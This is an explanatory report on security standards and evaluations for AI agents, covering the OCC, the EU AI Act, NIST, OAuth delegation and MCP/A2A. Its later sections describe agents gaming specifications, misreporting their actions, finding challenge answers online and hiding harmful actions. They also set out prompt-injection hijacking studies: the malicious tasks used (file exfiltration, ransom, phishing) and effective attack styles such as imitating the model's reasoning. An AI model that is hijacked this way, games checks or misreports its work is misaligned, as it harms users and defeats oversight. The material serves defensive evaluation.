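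The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. An examiner might ask what a bank permits an agent to do, what would happen if the agent failed, who is accountable for it, and what evidence the bank has that its controls still work. The OCC suggests stricter controls as the potential consequences grow. It judges risk by those consequences, how much authority the bank gives the agent, and how closely people supervise it. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

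The OCC words nearly all of this as things that banks "may" or "could" do, and expects examiners to allow for each bank's size, complexity and risk profile. It does not require banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Two examiners could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same agent, which would be a serious defect in a standard. But a bank cannot ignore an examiner as easily as it can ignore a security agency's guidance. The examiner can press the bank to explain a weak control, and staff who know what questions to expect will prepare answers. The framework may therefore change what banks do more than a precise standard that nobody asks them to follow.

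The OCC's approach also differs somewhat from the low-risk rule in the May guidance. The OCC lists payments and credit decisions among the uses of AI that examiners may encounter, supports reasonable adoption, and asks for stronger controls where the consequences are higher. For now, the security agencies would advise a bank against letting an agent release payments, while the bank's own supervisor would ask questions about the plan.

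### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a standard can gain legal effect while remaining voluntary. The AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the detail. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the committee adopts suitable international standards and also writes its own to support EU law.

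Once a standard is finished, the European Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard then gives a "presumption of conformity", which means a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees would have to show why. A provider may use another method but must then persuade the authorities that it is good enough, so most companies will probably prefer the standard.

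EN 304 223 does not offer this advantage, even though it is a European standard about AI security. EVS's catalogue entry for the Estonian edition lists no related directives or regulations. A company could conform to every provision and still have to prove separately that its agent meets the AI Act.

JTC 21's standards have been late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. Their objection has some weight, because companies are supposed to trust a standard partly because competing interests have negotiated it. One standard, EN 18286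 on quality management, was ready in July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*.

Legislators eventually moved the law to fit the standards. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

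- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement was partly meant to give companies access to the standards before they had to comply. Even if JTC 21 meets its target, providers of stand-alone systems will have about eleven months to apply the standards, minus the time the Commission needs for its review.

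Most agents fall outside these rules. The building firm's email assistant would not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened the firm's job applicants probably would. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The Act also distinguishes changes that a provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. A provider that cannot measure drift cannot tell when its agent has been substantially modified, so the lack of a pass condition for goal drift is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

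The same paper recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sensible because an assessor can compare the inventory with the agent's actual permissions without interpreting the agent's goals.

### Existing standards and missing ones

In the same guidance, the six agencies complain of "the immaturity of relevant standards" and tell organisations to fit agents into existing security frameworks. These statements are consistent because they concern different standards.

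General security standards are mature, so organisations have no good reason to wait for agent standards before they fix shared passwords. The agencies recommend OAuth 2.0, a widely used method for granting software limited access to an account, and NIST's guidance on zero trust. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has an established certification industry.

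Standards for AI agents would have to cover problems that older standards rarely did, such as how to tell whether an agent is acting for its user or for the writer of an email it has read, and how much authority it may pass to another agent. Before a workshop on digital identity in March 2026, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security study group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), told the ITU that "we have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner". Suppliers had their own solutions, which did not necessarily work together. NIST has since begun to write guidance for agents, and the ITU's group has started a technical report on methods for evaluating agents' security.

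EN 304 223 belongs between these groups, since it is specific to AI but not to agents. The NCSC's May summary blurred this distinction. It directed organisations to the standard for good practice and recommended temporary credentials among other measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Temporary credentials are good advice, but EN 304 223 has no provision on how long a credential may last, so a company could conform to the standard and still give its agent a key that never expires.

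The citations in these documents are circular. The NCSC helped write the 2023 guidelines that led to the British Code and then to EN 304 223. ETSI cites those guidelines in the standard, and the NCSC and its partners list the standard as further reading in their 2026 guidance. Because much of the advice has the same origin, these documents do not independently confirm one another.

The agencies do not say which of their 100-odd recommendations an existing standard already covers, so a buyer could ask for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and wrongly believe it had dealt with agent security. The certificate covers how the supplier manages information security, not whether its agent resists a malicious email. To check the agent's resistance, the buyer would have to specify its own test in the contract and decide what result to accept.

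## Security standards for agents now being written

Several bodies are working on standards and guidelines that might eventually spare buyers from writing their own security tests for agents. As of December 2026, most of the finished technical standards had been written for other software, while NIST's documents specifically about agents were largely drafts, outlines and statements of principle.

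### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026, partly for commercial reasons. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that without confidence in agents, and a common way to connect them, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". CAISI leads the work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research. The initiative has three pillars:

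- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, writes voluntary guidelines and promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Community-led protocols.** A protocol is a set of rules by which programs exchange messages. NIST looks for obstacles that stop different suppliers' agents from working together, and the NSF pays for work on the security of open-source projects.
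- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops security evaluations.

None of the pillars is a set of requirements. The initiative began with three efforts to consult the public, which have reached different stages.

CAISI's request for information on agent security closed on 9 March. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, was among those that replied (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). Its members described a mismatch between the fine-grained decisions that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed. NIST plans to use the replies when it writes guidelines.

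The concept paper on agent identity and authorisation drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds working examples from commercial products. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments, an August post on bad identity practices and, on 27 October, NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

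NCCoE has not decided what to do next. Its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invites views on whether to build a demonstration or produce something else. The original plan was a practice guide showing in detail how NIST had set up agents in its own laboratory. An assessor could not fail a company for departing from such a guide, but a buyer could copy parts of the set-up into a contract.

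The third channel was a series of listening sessions about what holds back AI adoption in particular sectors. CAISI scheduled them to begin in April and wanted them to help it choose "concrete projects". The sessions could show which standards an industry needs, but they would not produce requirements directly.

### Telling a user from an agent

Suppose the building firm's manager gives the email assistant the password to the firm's payment service. When the assistant logs in, the service records that the manager logged in. If the assistant then pays the wrong merchant, the manager can deny having made the payment, and the service has no record showing which of them made it.

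NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, says that people now commonly hand their credentials to agents in this way. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under their own account causes the same confusion. The loss is greatest in fields such as finance and health, which depend on "non-repudiation", where nobody can plausibly deny an action they took.

The joint guidance recommends giving each agent a separate identity, which solves this problem if that identity is also linked to the person or organisation the agent works for. Much of the technology needed already exists. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying programs, can issue the agent a cryptographic identity. Under OAuth 2.0, an authorisation server then gives the agent a token listing what it may do, so the manager never has to share a password.

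A token can still hide an agent's involvement. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in 2020 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, distinguishes "impersonation" from "delegation". Under impersonation, the token names only the manager, so the payment service cannot tell that an agent is acting. A delegation token also names the assistant and identifies it as acting for the manager. The service can then apply a separate rule to agents, such as refusing any payment over £1,000 until a person confirms it.

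This works only if whoever runs the agent co-operates. An online shop cannot control its customers' agents, and a customer who shares a password with an agent makes it look like a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passwordless login, is exploring agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST says this work is at an early stage and expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is easier.

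### A payment through two agents

Things get harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the manager asks the email assistant to pay a timber merchant's invoice for £480. The assistant gives the job to a payments agent, which deals with the payment service. With existing standards, the firm could arrange it like this:

1. The manager logs in to the firm's authorisation server and lets the assistant arrange a payment of up to £500 to the merchant's account on file. A traditional OAuth permission might say only "payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can specify the amount and the payee.
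2. The server gives the assistant a token that names both the manager and the assistant. The token also names its "audience", the only recipient that should accept it, which here is the payments agent.
3. The assistant sends the job and the token to the payments agent. That token is no use at the payment service, because the audience is wrong. The payments agent therefore proves its own identity to the authorisation server and exchanges the token for a narrower one.
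4. The payments agent sends the new token to the payment service with a proof signed by its secret key. This technique, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to the key, so a thief who copies the token alone cannot use it.
5. The payment service checks who issued the token, its audience and expiry time, the proof, and whether the payment is within the limits. It then pays the merchant.

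The authority shrinks at each step (the figures are illustrative):

| Holder | May pay | Who accepts the authority | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Any approved vendor, up to £20,000 | The firm's systems | As long as the manager holds the job |
| Assistant | The timber merchant, up to £500 | The payments agent | One hour |
| Payments agent | The timber merchant, up to £480 | The payment service | Five minutes |

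An assessor could test much of this. For example, the assessor could present the assistant's token directly to the payment service, or ask to exchange it for one worth £5,000, and both attempts should fail. But the second result depends on how the firm configured its server, because the exchange standard leaves that decision to the server's policy.

Even a well-configured chain has gaps. A limit of £480 per payment does not limit the total, so a payments agent that sent a £480 request three times would pay out £1,440 unless the service tracked which tokens it had already honoured. The exchange standard also allows earlier agents in the chain to be recorded, but the service should treat them as information only and base its decision on the user and the current agent. If the firm learns that the assistant has been behaving oddly, the record will be more useful to an investigator than to the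 payment service.

A draft specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry more of the original authorisation along a chain of agents, so that authority narrows with each delegation.

### Taking authority back

Suppose the manager realises at 10:02 that the invoice is a duplicate and cancels the assistant's permission. The payments agent obtained its own token at 10:01, valid until 10:06. The exchange standard does not require that cancelling a token also cancel those derived from it. Unless the firm has linked the two tokens itself, the payments agent can still pay the invoice until 10:06.

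The payment service could check with the authorisation server before every payment that the token is still valid. That closes the gap but adds a request to each payment, and payments stop if the server is down.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The recommendations cover ordinary logins and connections between programs as well as agents, so an organisation would still have to turn them into firm limits before an assessor could pass or fail it.

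### What a valid token cannot prove

A hijacked agent still holds valid credentials, so preventing a fraudulent payment depends largely on how precisely the manager worded the approval. If the manager approved a payment to the account on file, and a malicious email then causes the assistant to substitute another account, the payment service will refuse the payment. If the manager approved only "the merchant's invoice", the assistant could fill in the attacker's account and the payment would pass every check. Identity standards can establish which agent acted and what it was allowed to do, but not whether the manager wanted this particular payment.

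Several questions the NCCoE put to the public in February concern this difficulty. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent might convey the intent behind an action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need to take. They also asked what happens when an agent combines information. An employee may be entitled to see each of five documents but not the conclusion an agent draws from all of them.

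Asking the manager to approve every step would cause the approval fatigue that Doshi and colleagues described. Attackers already exploit this fatigue by sending someone login prompts until the person accepts one. NIST mentions a possible improvement called "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of actions in advance. A flight plan for the timber invoice could list one merchant, one account and one amount. An assessor could also compare the plan with the agent's log, which is much easier than judging whether the agent's goal has drifted.

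Booth and colleagues limited the first phase of the NCCoE's work to agents inside an enterprise, which excludes one of the hardest cases, "external agents from untrusted sources". The chain above fits that scope if the building firm runs the payment service itself. If a bank runs the service, it receives requests from somebody else's agents and has to decide how far to trust both the agents and the firm's authorisation server.

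Industry groups are publishing guidance while these standards are being written. On 20 March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, a set of secure design patterns offered as advice rather than as a standard.

### NIST's control overlays

Of NIST's projects, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) is the most likely to produce something assessors can use. It builds on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from which US federal agencies must select protections for their systems. Assessment procedures for those controls already exist. An overlay adapts a selection of the controls to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance.

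Two of the five planned use cases concern agents, one for organisations that use a single agent and one for those that use several together. NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, following the White House's order on terminology.

The agent overlay is some way off, since it is the last of five in the planned order. NIST at first hoped to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. An outline from January 2026 moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, April to June (NIST, 2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* shows that the outline was still the newest document on the project page when NIST updated it in October. NIST intends to finalise the whole series in 2027, if it has the resources.

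The January outline concerns predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down, but it gives an idea of how precise the overlays may be. In the eleven sample controls it worked through, NIST left the wording of every requirement unchanged and filled in a setting for only one control. Everything else it added was discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control.

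Under the setting for vulnerability scanning, organisations must scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals they choose themselves. An assessor can check the first condition by comparing the scan date with the deployment date. Checking the second requires judging which changes are significant, and for the third, the organisation sets the interval against which it will be assessed.

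The entry on least privilege is looser. NIST writes that organisations "consider" giving training pipelines, model services and monitoring agents unique identities. A company could consider this, reject it and still comply with the text. The underlying control does require least privilege, so an assessor could still test for it, but the overlay would add little to that test.

The entry on detecting unauthorised commands should also be revised before it goes into the agent volume. NIST suggests examining incoming data "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified", which is reasonable for a model that reads temperature sensors. But for an agent built on an LLM, this is the comparison that David C of the UK's NCSC warned against.

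These are early samples, and NIST asked reviewers whether the level of detail was right. If the final overlays resemble the samples, they will be more useful for planning an organisation's defences than for certifying an agent.

### Risk Management Framework 2.0 and a common vocabulary

NIST's best-known AI document is its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for comment. NIST's illustration for the draft shows the same four functions as the first version: govern, map, measure and manage.

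The first version describes outcomes, such as an organisation understanding and documenting its legal obligations, and lets the organisation decide how to achieve them. An assessor can ask to see the documents but has no threshold for judging whether a system is secure. Version 2.0 is a draft and its wording may change, so a buyer would be unwise to write it into a contract yet.

NIST is also updating its taxonomy of attacks. On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft that focuses on attacks on agents and ways to reduce the harm, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but it would let two laboratories be sure they mean the same attack when they use the same name. The January overlay outline links each control to a numbered attack in the taxonomy's previous edition, and the agent overlay could likewise link its controls to the draft's new index of attacks on agents.

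### ISO, IEC and the IETF

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its main certifiable standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can check, for example, whether the organisation has assessed an AI system's impact on people. Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation and not the security of its agents.

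The same subcommittee's 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an "AI agent" as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is much broader than an LLM with tools and might include a robot vacuum cleaner. A drafter who borrowed it unchanged could impose rules about prompt injection on machines that never read text.

The IETF's standards are much more detailed. They mark requirements with the word "MUST", and engineers can test whether a program meets them. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, and the extensions for specifying a payment and tying a token to a key date from 2023. None of these was written for LLM agents, but they make up most of the payment chain described above.

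The newer standards are unfinished. In August, NIST listed two of them as "emerging". Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with how programs identify themselves across different systems. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant helps software use a company login to get access to another application. An IETF draft can change or lapse, so a supplier that claims to conform to one should say which version.

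### How agents reach tools and one another

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the best-known protocol for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later passed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. An agent can use MCP to discover which tools a server offers and then call them. MCP relies on OAuth for authorisation, which is why the NCCoE included it in its concept paper.

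The June 2025 version of MCP contains some requirements that an assessor could test in minutes. A server that uses MCP's authorisation rules must refuse a token meant for a different service, and must not pass a client's token on to another service. Each rule would block a way of misusing the tokens in the payment chain. But authorisation is optional in that version, so a server could follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone. The protocol also only recommends, with a "SHOULD", that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

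MCP also lets software ask the user for more information during a task, such as which of two invoices to pay, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess. Software could also use this feature to ask for a password, and the protocol includes a warning against using it for sensitive information.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and how to log in. The building firm's assistant could use these cards to find a payments agent. An assessor can check that a card has the right format and that the agent requires the login method the card lists. These checks don't establish whether the card describes the agent's skills accurately, and the six agencies have already warned that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

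Conforming to either protocol mainly shows that two programs can parse each other's messages. A correctly formatted message can carry an attacker's instructions as easily as legitimate content.

| Work | Status in December 2026 | Can an assessor test against it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way | No; it is a programme of work |
| NCCoE project on agent identity | Comments summarised and principles published; form of the project undecided | No; the planned practice guide would be an example to copy |
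| Control overlays for agents | Planned as the last volume, for 2027 | Not yet; the underlying controls are testable |
| Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Draft, open for comment | The first version has outcomes but no pass marks |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Draft, open for comment | No; it supplies terms |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | Yes, but the test is of the organisation |
| OAuth 2.0 and its published extensions | Published between 2012 and 2023 | Yes, for how programs handle tokens |
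| Transaction Tokens and WIMSE | In development | Only against a named draft |
| MCP and A2A | Published and in use | Partly; important protections are optional or left to the operator |

### Lists of risks and attacks

Security agencies also refer readers to two community resources that are easy to mistake for standards. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list runs from the hijacking of an agent's goal to rogue agents, and recommends ways to reduce each risk.

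MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains a catalogue of AI attack techniques and case studies called ATLAS. It breaks an intrusion into the steps an attacker would take, which makes it more useful for planning an attack exercise than OWASP's list, which helps developers decide what to worry about first.

Neither the OWASP Top 10 nor ATLAS is a test that an agent can pass. A supplier that advertises an agent as "covering the OWASP Top 10" might have blocked thousands of hijacking attempts or only discussed each heading in a meeting. A buyer could make the claim more meaningful by requiring the supplier to attack the agent with named ATLAS techniques and share the results. The buyer would still have to decide how many attempts to require, how skilled the attackers should be and how many successful attacks to tolerate.

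## What an evaluation of an agent measures

No single test can establish whether an agent is secure, so a buyer who writes a security test into a contract has to decide what it should measure. Evaluators can measure what an agent can do, what it tends to do, what an attacker can make it do, and whether the safeguards around it work. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

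### Four tests of one email assistant

Suppose the building firm hires a tester to examine its email assistant. She starts with capability and sends the assistant 200 ordinary questions from invented suppliers. It answers 196 correctly. (These figures are illustrative.)

She then looks at the assistant's tendencies, which some evaluators call propensities. She deletes a delivery date from the calendar and watches what the assistant does without instructions for handling the gap. It might say that it doesn't know, make up a date, or search the director's mail until it finds one. In the last case the supplier gets the right answer, which would count as a success in the capability test, even though the assistant read mail it had no need to read.

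Singapore AISI (2026) and its Korean counterpart tested three agents in scenarios modelled on real deployments, and found that agents that completed a task had often looked up unnecessary information or disclosed information to the wrong people. No agent was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario, and the results indicated that evaluators should measure capability and safe data handling separately. NIST's request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026), like the May guidance, listed specification gaming and misaligned objectives among the risks.

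Next, the tester hides malicious instructions in some of the suppliers' messages. The assistant's 196 correct answers do little to predict whether it will follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models' resistance to such attacks with their scores on difficult science questions. The link was weak and could easily be due to chance. Two of the models scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on one succeeded nearly twice as often as on the other. A poor agent may also look secure because it isn't capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

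For the last test, the tester assumes that an attack has fooled the model. She replaces the model with a short script that tries to forward bank details to a stranger, and checks whether the firm's proxy holds the message for approval. The result doesn't depend on the model. If the model had resisted every poisoned message, the firm might never have discovered that somebody had switched the proxy off. But a script only tests the tricks its author thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular checks on whether the agent itself can get past filters, monitors, communication barriers and human approval.

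Official evaluations also keep these measurements separate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried let an outsider hijack the model, but it never refused to help its own user on ten tasks that involved writing software exploits.

CAISI also changed the configuration between tests. It measured the capabilities of several American models with their system-level safeguards off, to find the most they could do, and measured agent security with those safeguards on. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a buyer can't treat the two scores as describing the same configuration.

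### The parts of a test

An evaluation has seven main parts, and changing any of them can change the result. The May 2026 guidance includes advice on most of them, spread over several chapters.

| Part | A possible choice for the email assistant | What the May 2026 guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker can send email but has no account at the firm | Base scenarios on relevant threat models, using current lists such as OWASP's and MITRE's |
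| Task | Answer a supplier's question about a delivery | Include edge cases beyond typical training conditions |
| Environment | A copy of the mailbox, filled with invented messages | Test in a sandbox before live use; vary the timing and the presence of other agents |
| Harness | The tools, permissions and approval steps the firm will really use | Test at several levels of autonomy, and with different tools, models and access |
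| Elicitation | Several tries at each task, with a prompt written for this model | Generate several responses and keep the best; prompt for multi-step reasoning; allow more computing per task |
| Number of runs | Each message 25 times | Repeat capability evaluations throughout development; no number given |
| Scoring | A fail if bank details leave the firm, whatever the assistant reports | Use results to check existing controls; no pass mark given |

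The threat model describes who the attacker is, what they know and what they can reach. A former employee who knows the suppliers' names and how the assistant replies to them is a stronger attacker than a stranger who has to guess who the firm's suppliers are. A test against the stranger therefore doesn't show whether the assistant would resist the former employee.

An agent's score depends on the harness and elicitation as well as the model, though people tend to report it as if it belonged to the model alone. CAISI's scores on one well-known set of programming tasks tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it attributes to probable differences in the standing instructions, the harness and the token budget. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most an agent can do, and small omissions can lead them to underestimate it. When CAISI left out a prompt that GLM-5.2's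 developer had supplied for mathematics, the model's scores were 5–10% lower.

In a capability test, more elicitation gives a better estimate of the most an agent could do. Attackers in an attack test need to make the same kind of effort, because a low success rate may only mean that they gave up early. Elicitation can also be dangerous, and AISI's staff had relaxed the usual restrictions in their July tests in order to do it.

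The guidance also recommends red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, and "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The agencies want some of this testing to examine an agent's tendencies, using adversarial tests designed to catch specification gaming.

Scoring needs care because an agent's own report may be wrong. Singapore AISI and its partner saw agents whose claims did not match their actions, and found gaps in how automated judges interpreted behaviour. A mechanical check can also miss how an agent got its answer. CAISI reviewed transcripts of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent passes by submitting a secret string. GPT-5 had found the answer online three times, and o3 once. The scoring program passed all four attempts because the string was correct.

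### CAISI's hijacking study

CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank.

Each AgentDojo scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one. The user gives the agent the legitimate task, and the agent then comes across material containing an attack that directs it to the malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed.

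CAISI tested an agent built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024 and which was among the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI staff fixed faults in the framework and added more serious malicious tasks. The agent frequently followed instructions to carry out these tasks, which included running a program from an untrusted address, sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

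The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then had red-teamers write new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They tested the new attacks on workspace tasks they had held back, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Both tests used the same model, and the difference came from the attackers' work. A supplier quoting the 11% would have been describing how its agent handled old attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the office they were targeting.

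CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The mildest was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. The most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but individual rates varied widely. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. Stealing data had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, because one theft could do far more harm than many stray emails.

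All of those figures came from single attempts. Because an LLM's responses vary, CAISI also tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### Newer official results

A much larger test followed in late 2025, when the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK institute, CAISI and several developers. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

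Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more successful methods included messages that imitated the model's own reasoning, told it to stop being critical, or promised rewards and threatened punishment. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model.

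The success rate depends heavily on whether the agent must also hide the harmful action for an attempt to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its rate when both are required is 8.5%. The more robust models, including Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. A firm whose payments agent sends money to a thief loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it, so the relevant figure for that firm is the higher one, which counts every harmful action.

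The organisers also gave attackers an unusual amount of information. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote the attack, and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The extra information supports that claim, but the rates also include clumsy first attempts by inexperienced participants, so a skilled attacker could well succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

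The choice of attacks affects the results as much as it did in 2025. The researchers tested whether attacks that had beaten one model also worked on others. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who used only the Qwen3 VL attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. Gray Swan has therefore kept running the competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

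CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used a private test called HijackEval, in which agents work with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI took 31 public attacks and, for each model, chose the one that worked best on a set of practice scenarios. It then measured that attack on separate scenarios, covering four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering the attack. The attack chosen for GLM-5.2 had a success rate of zero.

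CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, running the search five times on one malicious task. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist the attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The comparison with the American models was partly between products, because they had their developers' system-level safeguards while GLM-5.2 had none added, as would be the case if a company simply downloaded and ran it.

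### From one attempt to many

An attacker can send the building firm's assistant more than one email, so the firm needs to know the chance that any of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose *p* is 5%. The assistant resists one attempt with probability 0.95, and twenty in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once 64% of the time. The same calculation with the highest and lowest rates from the competition gives these results:

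| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% (illustrative) | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A low attack success rate delays an attacker who has to write each message by hand, but it protects much less against a program that can send a thousand.

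CAISI's own figures show that this formula can be misleading. If each attempt in its 2025 study had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. The success rate after 25 attempts should therefore have been almost exactly 100%, but it was 80%.

The most likely explanation is that some cases were much harder for the attacker than others. For example, if each attempt had about a 71% chance of success in four fifths of the cases and no chance in the rest, the average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25, because repeating the attack would help only in the vulnerable cases.

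The competition results show the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 325 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were spread evenly, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. The model was less vulnerable than the formula implies in most scenarios and more vulnerable in a few. A buyer should therefore ask for results by scenario, because the 0.5% average may understate the risk if the buyer's own use of the agent resembles one of the 13.

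### What a clean result can show

Now suppose the tester sends the assistant 100 poisoned messages and none works. The assistant's failure rate could still be above zero, because an assistant that fails on 1% of such messages would pass this test more than a third of the time.

When an agent completes 100 trials without a failure, statisticians calculate the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. For a 95% upper bound, they solve (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* is just under 3%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of 100 would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this bound.

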